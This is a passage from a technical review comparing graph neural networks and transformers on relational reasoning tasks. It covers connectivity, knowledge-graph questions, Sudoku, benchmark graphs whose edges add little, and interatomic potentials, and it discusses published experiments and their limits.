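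Stoll and colleagues prove that a transformer whose bias contains only the edges can tell apart exactly the graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can. It therefore cannot separate the ring of six nodes from the two triangles. Extra features can separate them, such as the probability that a random walk is back at its starting node after a given number of steps. After three steps on a triangle, two of the eight possible walks are back at the start, so the probability is 1/4. On the ring it is zero, because a return takes an even number of steps. But return probabilities alone fail to separate some trees that the Weisfeiler-Leman test separates.

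### An algorithm for connectivity, and a shortcut

Another option is to give the transformer the graph's edges as data and train it to find which nodes are connected by a path. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with random graphs of 20 nodes, with an edge between each pair with probability 0.08. Two-layer transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind. They got almost no graph entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten nodes with every pair in a group connected. Further tuning and extra layers did not help.

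To explain this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that appends each layer's result to a node's vector instead of adding it. The input is the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 for every edge and 1s on the diagonal. The entry for nodes i and j in $A^k$ counts the k-step walks from i to j, including walks that stay at a node for a step, so it is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges joins them.

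Each node starts with a label for itself and its row of A, so the whole input is $h_0 = [I, A]$. With the simplest choice of weights, the first layer computes, up to a constant factor,

$$(h_0 h_0^\top)\,h_0 = (I + A^2)\,[I, A] = [\,I + A^2,\; A + A^3\,]$$

The highest power is $A^3$, so one layer covers paths of up to three edges. The next layer multiplies three such terms and reaches $A^9$. L layers handle every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most $3^L$.

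Message passing carries information across at most L edges in L rounds. The transformer reaches farther in L layers but needs wider vectors. After L layers, each of the n nodes holds $2^{L+1}n$ numbers, or 160 for 20 nodes and two layers. In effect, the transformer keeps a state for every pair of nodes, like the networks that did well on Floyd-Warshall.

Ye and colleagues also prove that the limit is exact if all the weights are nonnegative, because every such network with $L$ layers fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. They did not impose this restriction in training, but the trained networks behaved the same way. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks for nodes up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable at greater distances.

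Nodes in a chain of ten are at most nine edges apart, so the two-layer transformers could have solved the chains, and their failure came from training. In the simplified model, the learned weights split into two parts. One part carries out the algorithm. For two nodes with rows $a_i$ and $a_j$ in the adjacency matrix, it computes $a_i \cdot a_j$, which is positive only if the nodes are neighbours or share a neighbour. The other part multiplies the sums of the two rows, which amounts to multiplying the nodes' degrees.

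The product of two nodes' degrees is a useful shortcut on random graphs, where two nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component. It fails on a graph made of two separate groups of ten nodes, each fully connected. Every node has degree 10, counting its link to itself, so the shortcut gives 100 for two nodes in different groups, while the algorithm gives 0.

Training graphs with connected nodes more than $3^L$ edges apart reward the shortcut, because the algorithm cannot reach those pairs. Graphs with disconnected nodes penalise the shortcut. Ye and colleagues prove that, for nonnegative weights that already have the two-part form, the shortcut's weights go to zero if the penalty outweighs the reward.

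They then trained standard two-layer transformers only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, and these networks solved the two chains. In tests on the simplified model, including a few training graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but training only on graphs well below it worked poorly. A one-layer network, whose limit is 3, learned short chains but failed on longer ones when it was trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2.

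The GNNs that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained on breadth-first search also made errors because of node degree, so building the graph into the architecture does not prevent this kind of shortcut. The transformers are further limited by their input width, which depends on the number of nodes, so Ye and colleagues tested them on new kinds of graph but not on graphs with more nodes.

### How attention spreads out

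Even if the input format allows more items, ordinary attention becomes less sharp as their number grows. Suppose one item's score is 5 higher than each of the others. Its weight is $e^5/(e^5 + n - 1)$, which is 91% among 16 items but only 3.5% among 4,096. The network could compensate with a larger gap between scores, but training on small sets doesn't require one.

Mohsenvand tested this on a simple task, picking the highest-priority item from a set. A network that counted soft comparisons, trained on sets of at most 16 items, was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096 items. When hard yes-or-no comparisons replaced the soft ones, the same weights gave at least 99.96% accuracy at every size. The network had therefore learned the right comparisons but lost accuracy in combining them. The shortest-path networks of Xu, Zhang and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using min aggregation, since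 a minimum stays exact however many messages arrive.

### Relations learned from examples of pairs

A transformer can also learn a graph that never appears in its input. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained each network on a single directed graph. Every example was two node names and a label for whether a path leads from one to the other. The network had to infer the graph's structure from the training pairs to answer correctly on pairs left out of training. This is more like learning facts from text than reading a new graph.

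The transformers did very well on two-dimensional grids whose edges all point right or up. Each node in such a grid has two coordinates, and a path leads from u to v exactly when neither of v's coordinates is smaller than u's. A network that learns the coordinates can therefore tell whether a path exists by comparing them. Separate chains lack such a simple layout, because the network must also learn which chain each node belongs to.

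With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 nodes and 80% for 100, and it approached 100% from 200 nodes on. The 60% is lower than the score from always answering "no", which would be at least 67% because no more than a third of the test pairs were connected.

Larger networks did better on grids but not on chains, where having more nodes helped. One likely reason is that longer chains supply more positive examples. Ten chains of ten nodes contain 450 connected ordered pairs, while ten chains of 40 contain 7,800. A 10-by-10 grid contains 2,925, so part of the gap between grids and chains may also come from the number of examples. Roy and Saparov did not include a GNN, which would have a much easier task because it would need the edges as input.

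### Masks on knowledge-graph questions

*What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving a transformer a graph, and tested them on more realistic questions. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled edges, for example from a film to its director. A three-step question might go from a film to its actors, then to their other films, then to those films' directors. The MetaQA dataset has such questions about films, while WebQSP and CWQ use Freebase, a general knowledge base.

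All the networks use the same language encoder to read the question. Petersen and colleagues added up to four components to a transformer that works on the graph's nodes. One is a mask that limits each node's attention to its neighbours. The other three depend on the type of edge: a bias added to the attention score, a factor that multiplies the score, and a gate that controls how much information passes. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each network's top answer was correct.

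| Network | MetaQA, three steps | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 12.9 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Edge-type biases only | 12.9 | 49.1 | 2.1 |
| Mask only | 85.4 | 64.2 | 56.6 |
| All four components | 92.6 | 72.5 | 59.9 |
| Graphormer | 93.3 | 74.0 | 64.7 |
| R-GCN | 91.9 | 65.7 | 58.2 |

The mask alone added 72.5, 45.5 and 53.9 points to the plain transformer's scores. The other components added another 3.3 to 8.3 points. Petersen and colleagues conclude that the useful bias for such questions comes mainly from which nodes are connected, and much less from the types of connection.

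The gain from the mask looks so large partly because the plain transformer receives each node's degree but not which nodes share an edge, so it cannot follow a chain of facts. A more informative comparison is with Graphormer, a transformer that lets all nodes attend to one another and receives the graph through added features, such as the distance between two nodes. Graphormer scored higher than the masked network on all three benchmarks, although its CWQ score comes from only 500 questions. The transformer therefore needs information about the graph but does not need a mask.

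In principle, the edge-type biases should have been able to replace the mask. They apply only to connected pairs, so a large enough bias on every edge type would push almost all the attention onto neighbours. On WebQSP, the biases raised the score by 30 points.

Their failure on MetaQA may be due to a low learning rate. At each step, the optimiser, a version of Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which was at most 0.00002. Fifteen passes through the 114,196 training questions, in batches of 16, make about 107,000 steps. Since the learning rate fell during training, a bias that started at zero could have grown to only about 1.

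Suppose a node has five neighbours among 500 nodes and all the other scores are equal. A bias of 1 raises the neighbours' share of the attention from 1% to 2.7%, and raising it to 99% requires a bias of about 9. The paper does not include this estimate, but another of its results also suggests that the learning rate was too low. On one-step questions, the full network scored 63.5% at the standard rate, and 89.0% at a rate five times higher with only 5,000 training questions.

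Petersen and colleagues explain the mask's success with a theorem that following k edges takes a number of layers proportional to k, even when every node can attend to every other. This conflicts with the construction by Ye and colleagues, in which one layer covers three edges and two layers cover nine. The proof supports at most a weaker claim, that no fixed number of layers is enough for every k. A masked network is limited to one edge per layer, but that is because the mask imposes the limit.

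Another experiment removed some edge types from the training graph and restored them for testing. With two types removed, the masked transformer fell from 59.2% to 52.0% on two-step questions. R-GCN, a GNN with separate weights for each edge type, fell from 78.3% to 49.1%. Its weights for the missing types could not be trained, whereas a mask works for any edge. With only one type removed, R-GCN still scored higher than the transformer, at 57.6% to 53.7%.

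### Sudoku with and without its graph

Sudoku allows a closer comparison between built-in and learned relations because researchers have trained both kinds of network on the same puzzles. The player fills a 9-by-9 board so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit once. When the board is represented as a graph, each cell is a node with edges to the 20 cells that must differ from it: eight in its row, eight in its column and four more in its box. If a cell holds a 7, messages along its edges can rule out 7 in those 20 cells.

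Recurrent relational networks (2018) pass messages over this graph for many rounds with the same weights. In 2025, small recursive networks solved harder puzzles without receiving the graph. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, solved 55% of the puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark. *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and solved 87%. The model also raised accuracy on Maze-Hard, a set of path-finding puzzles, from 75% to 85%.

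*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 800,000 parameters that solved 99.999% of 422,786 test puzzles. The model keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell and, after each series of passes, removes those it predicts are impossible. If the board is still unfinished, it guesses one cell, and if it reaches a contradiction, it starts again. In 1.27 million attempts, it gave four wrong answers, and in its other failures it gave no answer.

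These results show that a network can solve Sudoku without a built-in graph. But the constraints are the same in every puzzle, so a transformer can learn once which cells conflict and store that in its weights. In a shortest-path task, the graph changes with every input, so the network must read the edges each time.

Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, then combined the puzzle's graph with the newer training methods. All four researchers work at Relational Intelligence, a company that builds such models. Their network passes messages among the cells, and after every 12 rounds it updates a separate vector that holds each cell's current answer. After 96 rounds, training compares the answers with the solution and adjusts the network's weights. The network then continues on the same puzzle from where it stopped, for up to 32 of these 96-round steps.

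The older method computes gradients through every round, which takes a lot of memory when there are many. The new network computes them through only the last 24 of its 96 rounds. It also learns to detect when its answer is complete, and it stops only when its confidence is high for every cell.

With about 32,000 parameters and 1,000 training puzzles, this network solved 98.7% of 1,000 test puzzles in one pass, which can take up to 1,024 steps of 96 rounds each. Running 64 slightly perturbed copies and choosing the most confident answer raised accuracy to 99.9%.

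A recurrent relational network of the same size, trained the older way, solved 13.2%. A transformer-based recursive model that treats the digits as interchangeable solved 41.1%. On 30-by-30 mazes with a single correct path, these two networks solved 5.8% and 11.3%, while the new network solved 99.9%. The recurrent relational network passes messages over the same graph as the new one, so the right graph alone was not enough for high accuracy.

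Salvatori and colleagues also varied the training while keeping the Sudoku graph and the number of parameters fixed. The table shows accuracy on validation puzzles after 128 steps. The four networks with 27 rounds per step trained for 150,000 updates and the others for 180,000.

| Rounds per step | Rounds with gradients | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 15.8% |
| 27 | 9 | 25.0% |
| 27 | 18 | 41.4% |
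| 27 | 27 | 87.2% |
| 48 | 12 | 31.9% |
| 48 | 24 | 61.2% |
| 96 | 12 | 34.4% |
| 96 | 24 | 89.6% |

With 27 rounds per step, backpropagating through all 27 rounds instead of 3 raised accuracy from 16% to 87%. Using more rounds per step also helped, but only when gradients covered enough rounds. Going from 48 rounds to 96 added 28 points when gradients covered 24 rounds, but less than three points when they covered 12. The 28-point gain is not entirely due to the extra rounds, because the 96-round network diverged at the original learning rate and was trained at half that rate.

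Two graphs can express the same Sudoku constraints, but the one with longer paths between cells needs gradients through more rounds of message passing. One graph connects cells directly. The other adds a node for each row, column and box and connects every cell to its three, so a message from one cell to another takes two rounds instead of one. Salvatori and colleagues tested both graphs in networks with 16,000 parameters that keep lists of possible digits, as Davis and colleagues do. With gradients through five rounds, accuracy was 97.5% with direct connections and 85.3% with the extra nodes. With gradients through ten rounds, it was 98.3% and 95.7%.

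Transformers at this size also did far worse than message-passing networks. Salvatori and colleagues trained small versions of the transformer of Davis and colleagues, including one with attention masked to the Sudoku graph. With 16,000 parameters, neither transformer passed 20%, and nor did the other networks in the comparison, except the message-passing networks, which reached about 99%. Masking attention to the graph, which helped so much on knowledge-graph questions, was therefore not enough here, even combined with recursion and lists of possible digits.

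The transformer with 800,000 parameters succeeds without the graph, so the results don't show that transformers need it. Building the relations into the network reduced the number of parameters by a factor of about 50. Algorithmic alignment predicts a saving in training examples, which the experiments don't measure. Measuring it would require training both kinds of network on, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 puzzles and comparing their accuracy.

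The message-passing network can be expected to need fewer training examples, partly because its graph stays the same under 3,359,232 symmetries of the board, such as swapping two rows within the same band of three. The network treats all these versions of a puzzle alike, so the only extra copies it needed in training were puzzles with their digits relabelled.

### Larger boards and formulas

The recursive transformers accept only inputs of a fixed size. A message-passing network can run on larger inputs if its graph keeps a similar local structure. Salvatori and colleagues tested this on the N-Queens puzzle, which asks for N queens on an N-by-N board with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. They gave each row, column and diagonal its own node, so every cell has exactly four neighbours on a board of any size, although the lines themselves contain more cells on larger boards. Connecting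 the cells directly would have made each cell's number of neighbours grow with the board.

After training on 10-by-10 boards, the best version solved 63% of 16-by-16 boards on average, whereas an exact algorithm would solve all of them. Some versions varied widely between training runs. A recurrent relational network on the same graph solved 2% after training with 64 rounds and 26% with 128, so more rounds in training helped the older design too, but 256 rounds did not fit in a single processor's memory.

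Boolean satisfiability was a harder task, which requires setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. The graph connects each variable to the clauses that contain it. Salvatori and colleagues trained on formulas with 40 to 200 variables from two families, SR and 3-SAT, then tested on SR formulas with 200 to 400 variables and 3-SAT formulas with 200 to 300. NeuroSAT, an earlier network, has more than six times as many parameters as their model.

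| Network | SR, training sizes | SR, larger | 3-SAT, training sizes | 3-SAT, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 37% | 5% | 42% | 11% |
| New network, one attempt | 37% | 8% | 43% | 18% |
| New network, best of 64 attempts | 56% | 27% | 63% | 45% |
| New network, recording firm choices | 73% | 12% | 76% | 30% |

The last version fixes variables one at a time and checks the formula as it goes. It performed best on formulas of familiar sizes but did worse than the 64 attempts on larger ones. All three versions use the same graph, so the graph cannot explain why their ranking changes with size.

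### General-purpose language models

General-purpose language models are the clearest evidence that a network can reason about relations without a graph built into its design. According to Ye and colleagues, Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models were almost perfect at deciding connectivity in small graphs. On the CLUTRR family stories, the best frontier reasoning model, given only the text, also outperformed Mohsenvand's combination of a smaller language model and a relational network.

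Petersen and colleagues report that SubgraphRAG, which retrieves part of the knowledge graph for the language model GPT-4o, scored 90.1% on WebQSP, while the best network in their own comparison scored 74.0%. But GPT-4o may have answered some of the questions using facts learned from its training text, without following the graph.

A relational module can still greatly improve a smaller model. Mohsenvand gave a 7-billion-parameter language model lists of statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and asked whether one person was another's ancestor. With 1,000 statements, the model alone answered 44% of these yes-or-no questions correctly. Mohsenvand then left the language model unchanged and trained a pair-based network on the model's representation of each sentence. After training on lists of at most 16 statements, the combined system answered every question about 1,000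 statements correctly in all six training runs.

A single general-purpose model that succeeds without built-in relations is enough to show that they are not necessary. Its success is much weaker evidence about how many training examples such relations save. General-purpose models learn from far more data, and with far more computation, than the networks in the theorems and controlled experiments, and their developers publish few details of the designs. A large model may have learned from a vast amount of text what a GNN gets from its graph, and no one has trained a matching model with the relations built in to measure how much less text it would need.

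## Results on real data, including graphs that do not help

Researchers rarely know the right algorithm for real data, and they must also choose what counts as an edge. The chosen edges may have nothing to do with the label. For example, a molecule's molar mass is the sum of its atoms' masses, regardless of how the atoms are bonded.

High accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that a GNN has learned to reason about relations. A more informative test is to remove the edges and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

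### Models that ignore the edges

Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, ran this test after finding that published scores were hard to trust. Of four well-known GNN papers they checked, one reported accuracy on the data used to choose its settings, and two left it unclear whether they had done the same. Errica and colleagues then ran more than 47,000 experiments with five GNNs on four chemical and five social datasets, giving every model the same features and data splits.

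Errica and colleagues also included baselines that ignore the edges. On three of the chemical datasets, the baseline counts the atoms of each type and passes the counts to a small MLP. On the other datasets, it is a small Deep Sets model. These baselines did better than the GNNs on some datasets. Either the task does not need the edges, or the GNNs fail to use them. Errica and colleagues note that the second explanation is hard to confirm, because whether a GNN uses the edges well also depends on the amount of data and the tuning.

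A GNN may also use edges that it ought to ignore. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, tested this with labels that depend only on the sum of the node features. They drew the edges at random, joining each pair of nodes with probability one half. Their GNN updates each node by

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j + b\Big)$$

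where N(i) is the set of neighbours of node i. Setting $W_2$ to zero makes the network ignore the graph, so it can represent the correct rule. It scored 94.5%, while the same network trained without any edges scored 97.5%. The gap is small, but a lack of expressivity cannot explain it.

A simplified network suggests where the error comes from. With one round, no activation function and a sum over all nodes at the end, the output is

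$$w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i \deg(i)\, x_i$$

because each node's features reach the total once directly and once through each neighbour. The correct rule needs only the first sum. But when a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest $\|w_1\|^2 + \|w_2\|^2$, and spreading the work over both sums keeps the weights small. If every node has r neighbours, the second sum is r times the first, and training arrives at $w_2 = r w_1$.

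With r = 5, each node counts in proportion to 1 + 5 deg(i). This weighting does no harm on the training graphs, where all nodes have the same degree. In a star of 20 nodes, however, the centre has weight 96 and each outer node has weight 6. In the experiments, a GNN trained on graphs with five neighbours per node made no errors on graphs with 10 or 15 neighbours per node, but its accuracy on stars was 76%. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that for some pairs of training and test distributions the error is at least 25%, even with unlimited training data.

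That theorem is about extrapolation, and the failure resembles the one an unneeded degree input caused in breadth-first search. But the three-point loss on random graphs occurred with no change in distribution. Large neighbour weights are not harmful in themselves, since the networks trained on regular graphs also had them and did better than those trained on the other kinds of graph.

How much the edges help varies widely on real data. The table shows some results from Bechler-Speicher and colleagues. Most are accuracy percentages; mol-hiv and mol-pcba use other scores, for which higher is also better.

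| Dataset | No edges (Deep Sets) | GraphConv | GATv2 | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 74.1 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| Enzymes | 64.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| D&D (proteins) | 77.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| NCI1 (small molecules) | 72.8 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| mol-hiv (small molecules) | 69.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| mol-pcba (small molecules) | 15.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Reddit-B (online discussions) | 80.9 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

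The model without edges did best on all three protein datasets, though its lead on Proteins is well within the variation between runs. On the small molecules, where the edges are chemical bonds, every GNN did clearly better than the model without edges.

Edges may be useful even when a model scores low with them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added edges between nodes of low degree, which makes the degrees more even, and marked them so that the network could tell them from the originals. This improved all four GNNs they tried on all 11 datasets. GATv2 rose from 73.5% to 76.5% on Proteins, passing the model without edges, so the original graph probably contained something useful. But the new edges also shorten the paths between nodes, and the researchers had one more setting to tune, the number of added edges, so more even degrees may not account for the whole gain.

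### Graphs chosen for convenience

Some standard datasets make it hard to learn anything about relations. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often build benchmark graphs without asking whether the edges help to predict the label. In traffic data, for instance, they connect two sensors if the distance between them is below a threshold, usually chosen by rule of thumb. Citations between papers are real relations, but a paper's text may indicate its subject better than its citations do. Many molecular datasets list atoms and bonds but omit the three-dimensional shape that many properties depend on.

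Accuracy measurements on small datasets are noisy. MUTAG has 188 molecules, so in the usual tenfold cross-validation each test set has about 19, and classifying one molecule differently changes the accuracy on that set by about five points. The position paper recommends that every benchmark include a well-tuned baseline that uses only the set of node features.

In *Graph Label Alignment*, Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) measured how well graph structure and node features each predict the label on their own. They trained two simple classifiers on 48 numbers that summarise each graph's structure, and then on the average of its node features with the edges removed. Across 19 datasets, the classifiers' accuracy correlated strongly with that of four GNNs, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.96. If either summary is enough to predict the label, a GNN can score well without relating particular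 features to particular positions in the graph.

The correlation is weaker among similar datasets. Some of the 19 have ten or more possible answers, and every method tends to score lower on those than on yes-or-no questions. For the GCN, the correlation with the average of the two scores is 0.94 over all 19 datasets. Calculating from the published accuracies gives 0.76 for the 12 datasets with yes-or-no labels, and 0.39 without the AIDS dataset, on which the GCN scores 98%.

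Akula and colleagues also built datasets called Twins, in which the label can't be predicted from the graph structure or the node types alone. All classes have the same kind of graph and equal numbers of three node types. In one class the types are assigned to nodes at random, and in another they depend on each node's role, such as its PageRank score. With two classes, the networks scored 43% to 50%, no better than guessing.

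Akula and colleagues suggest that averaging over the nodes at the end discards the link between a node's role and its features. But one round of message passing before that average already gives more weight to the features of nodes with more neighbours, much as in the formula for the simplified network. In an undirected graph, PageRank closely follows the number of neighbours, so a GNN should be able to detect at least the PageRank version. Training, as well as the final average, probably contributes to its failure there.

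### Message passing added after training

According to the theory of algorithmic alignment, message passing helps during training because it leaves the network a simpler step to learn. But Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Inherently Good Generalizers*, found that on many popular tasks a network gets most of the benefit of message passing even when it is used only after training.

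They trained an ordinary MLP to classify each node from its own features. At test time they kept its weights and inserted message-passing steps that have no weights. The table compares this hybrid with SGC, a GNN that first averages features over neighbourhoods and then applies an MLP. In the SGC version of the hybrid, the MLP trains on each node's own features and receives the averaged features only at test time. All figures are percentages of nodes classified correctly, measured on nodes absent from the training graph.

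| Dataset | MLP | MLP with message passing at test time | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 55.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 56.2 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| Amazon Photo (products) | 75.6 | 86.5 | 83.4 |
| OGBN, products | 56.2 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| OGBN, citations | 53.9 | 62.7 | 68.6 |

On the three smaller datasets, the hybrid did at least as well as the GNN. On the two large ones, it achieved about 93% and 60% of the GNN's gain over the MLP. The GNN also fitted the training data better on those two, and Yang and colleagues suggest that large graphs need a more expressive network during training.

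The gain probably arises because papers mostly cite papers on the same subject, so averaging a paper's words with those of its neighbours reduces the noise, as in the random graphs with two communities. The hybrid also uses information from neighbours that the MLP doesn't have, so not all of the difference should be called generalisation. On graphs whose edges mostly join nodes with different labels, the hybrid does worse than the MLP wherever the GNN does. Ayday and colleagues point out that general error bounds cannot explain why GNNs do well on one kind of graph and badly on the other.

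Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation in the NTK regime, where a prediction is the product w · φ(x) of learned weights and fixed features. The hybrid keeps the MLP's w but uses the GNN's φ. Far from the training data, the hybrid becomes linear, as an MLP does, but the bound on its convergence allows this to happen more slowly if nodes have many neighbours unlike themselves. The hybrid could therefore predict better than the MLP just outside the training range, though the bound does not guarantee it.

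The same method would not work for shortest paths. A node's own features do not determine its distance from the source, so an MLP trained on single nodes could learn little more than a typical distance, and taking minimums afterwards would not fix that. The hybrid's success therefore shows that classifying papers by subject involves very little relational reasoning. That success is not evidence against algorithmic alignment, but a GNN's lead on such tasks is also poor evidence for it.

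### Molecules and materials

Predicting the energy of a group of atoms is a better test, because the answer depends on the distances between the atoms. *Position* lists the discovery of antibiotics and advances in weather forecasting as successes of GNNs. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds the simulation of matter, but describes GNNs elsewhere as sometimes only matching a strong baseline.

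In simulations, the network replaces a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. It takes the position and chemical element of each atom and predicts the total energy and the force on each atom. A GNN usually joins atoms that lie within a cutoff distance, passes messages between them, and adds up one energy contribution per atom. This design suits the physics because distant atoms barely affect each other. Sharing one small function among all the atoms helps more here than in the furthest-pair task, because the force labels give each atom its own target.

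Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, asked which parts of this design a network could learn from data instead. They estimated how many altered copies of each structure a network would need in training to learn that a change leaves the energy the same, to a resolution of 0.1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre).

| Change that leaves the energy the same | Copies needed |
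|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifting a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |

Their network therefore learns rotations from data, but it still uses the local graph and does not depend on node order. With 730 million parameters, it identified stable materials about as well as eSEN, a GNN with rotations built in. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed materials and false alarms, were 0.924 and 0.925 respectively. On the SPICE molecular dataset, a version with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the training data, although each pass probably took less compute. So building in rotations seems to reduce the number of training passes more than it improves final accuracy.

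Kreiman, Bai and colleagues also removed the graph in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). They gave a standard language-model transformer the raw coordinates of every atom and let each atom attend to all the others. They compared it with a small eSEN trained on the same four million examples from the OMol25 dataset, and tested both on molecules with chemical compositions absent from training. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

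| | eSEN (GNN) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training compute, in arithmetic operations | about 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Energy error (meV) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time for 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error is 9% lower, but its force error is 41% higher, and most simulations rely mainly on forces. It runs faster despite its size because current hardware and software suit transformers well. In simulations of ten molecules, its distances between atoms were closer to the reference than eSEN's, but the reference came from a larger neural network, not a quantum-mechanical calculation.

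The transformer appears to have learned something like the missing graph. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms falls off roughly as the inverse square of their distance and drops away at around 6 to 12 Å, where GNN designers usually set the cutoff. Later layers reach further than a fixed cutoff would allow, especially for isolated atoms. Attention weights are not forces, though, because a message's effect also depends on its content. In a test with artificial energies proportional to 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, attention fell off more steeply for the steeper energies even with little data, but its exponents came close to the true ones only as the data and the model grew.

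The network was given more physics than the title suggests. Kreiman and colleagues trained it on rotated copies of the molecules, so it learned about rotations from the data. In the final stage of training, it also had no information about the order of the atoms. When they added such information, reordering the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average. No training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible orderings, so the 30! counted by Bigi and colleagues is far more than a transformer needs in training. Unlike an MLP, however, a transformer already applies the same weights to every atom.

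These results show that a network can do without a molecular graph when it has millions of examples and a billion parameters. They do not measure how many examples the graph saves, because Kreiman and colleagues trained the GNN on only one dataset size. The GNN's lower force error suggests that the graph still helps at four million examples.

Some newer transformers put part of the structure back. *OmniMol* (Elsharkawy, Mikuni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network pre-trained on a billion particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in accelerators. Every atom attends to every other, with an attention bias that encodes physical information about each pair.
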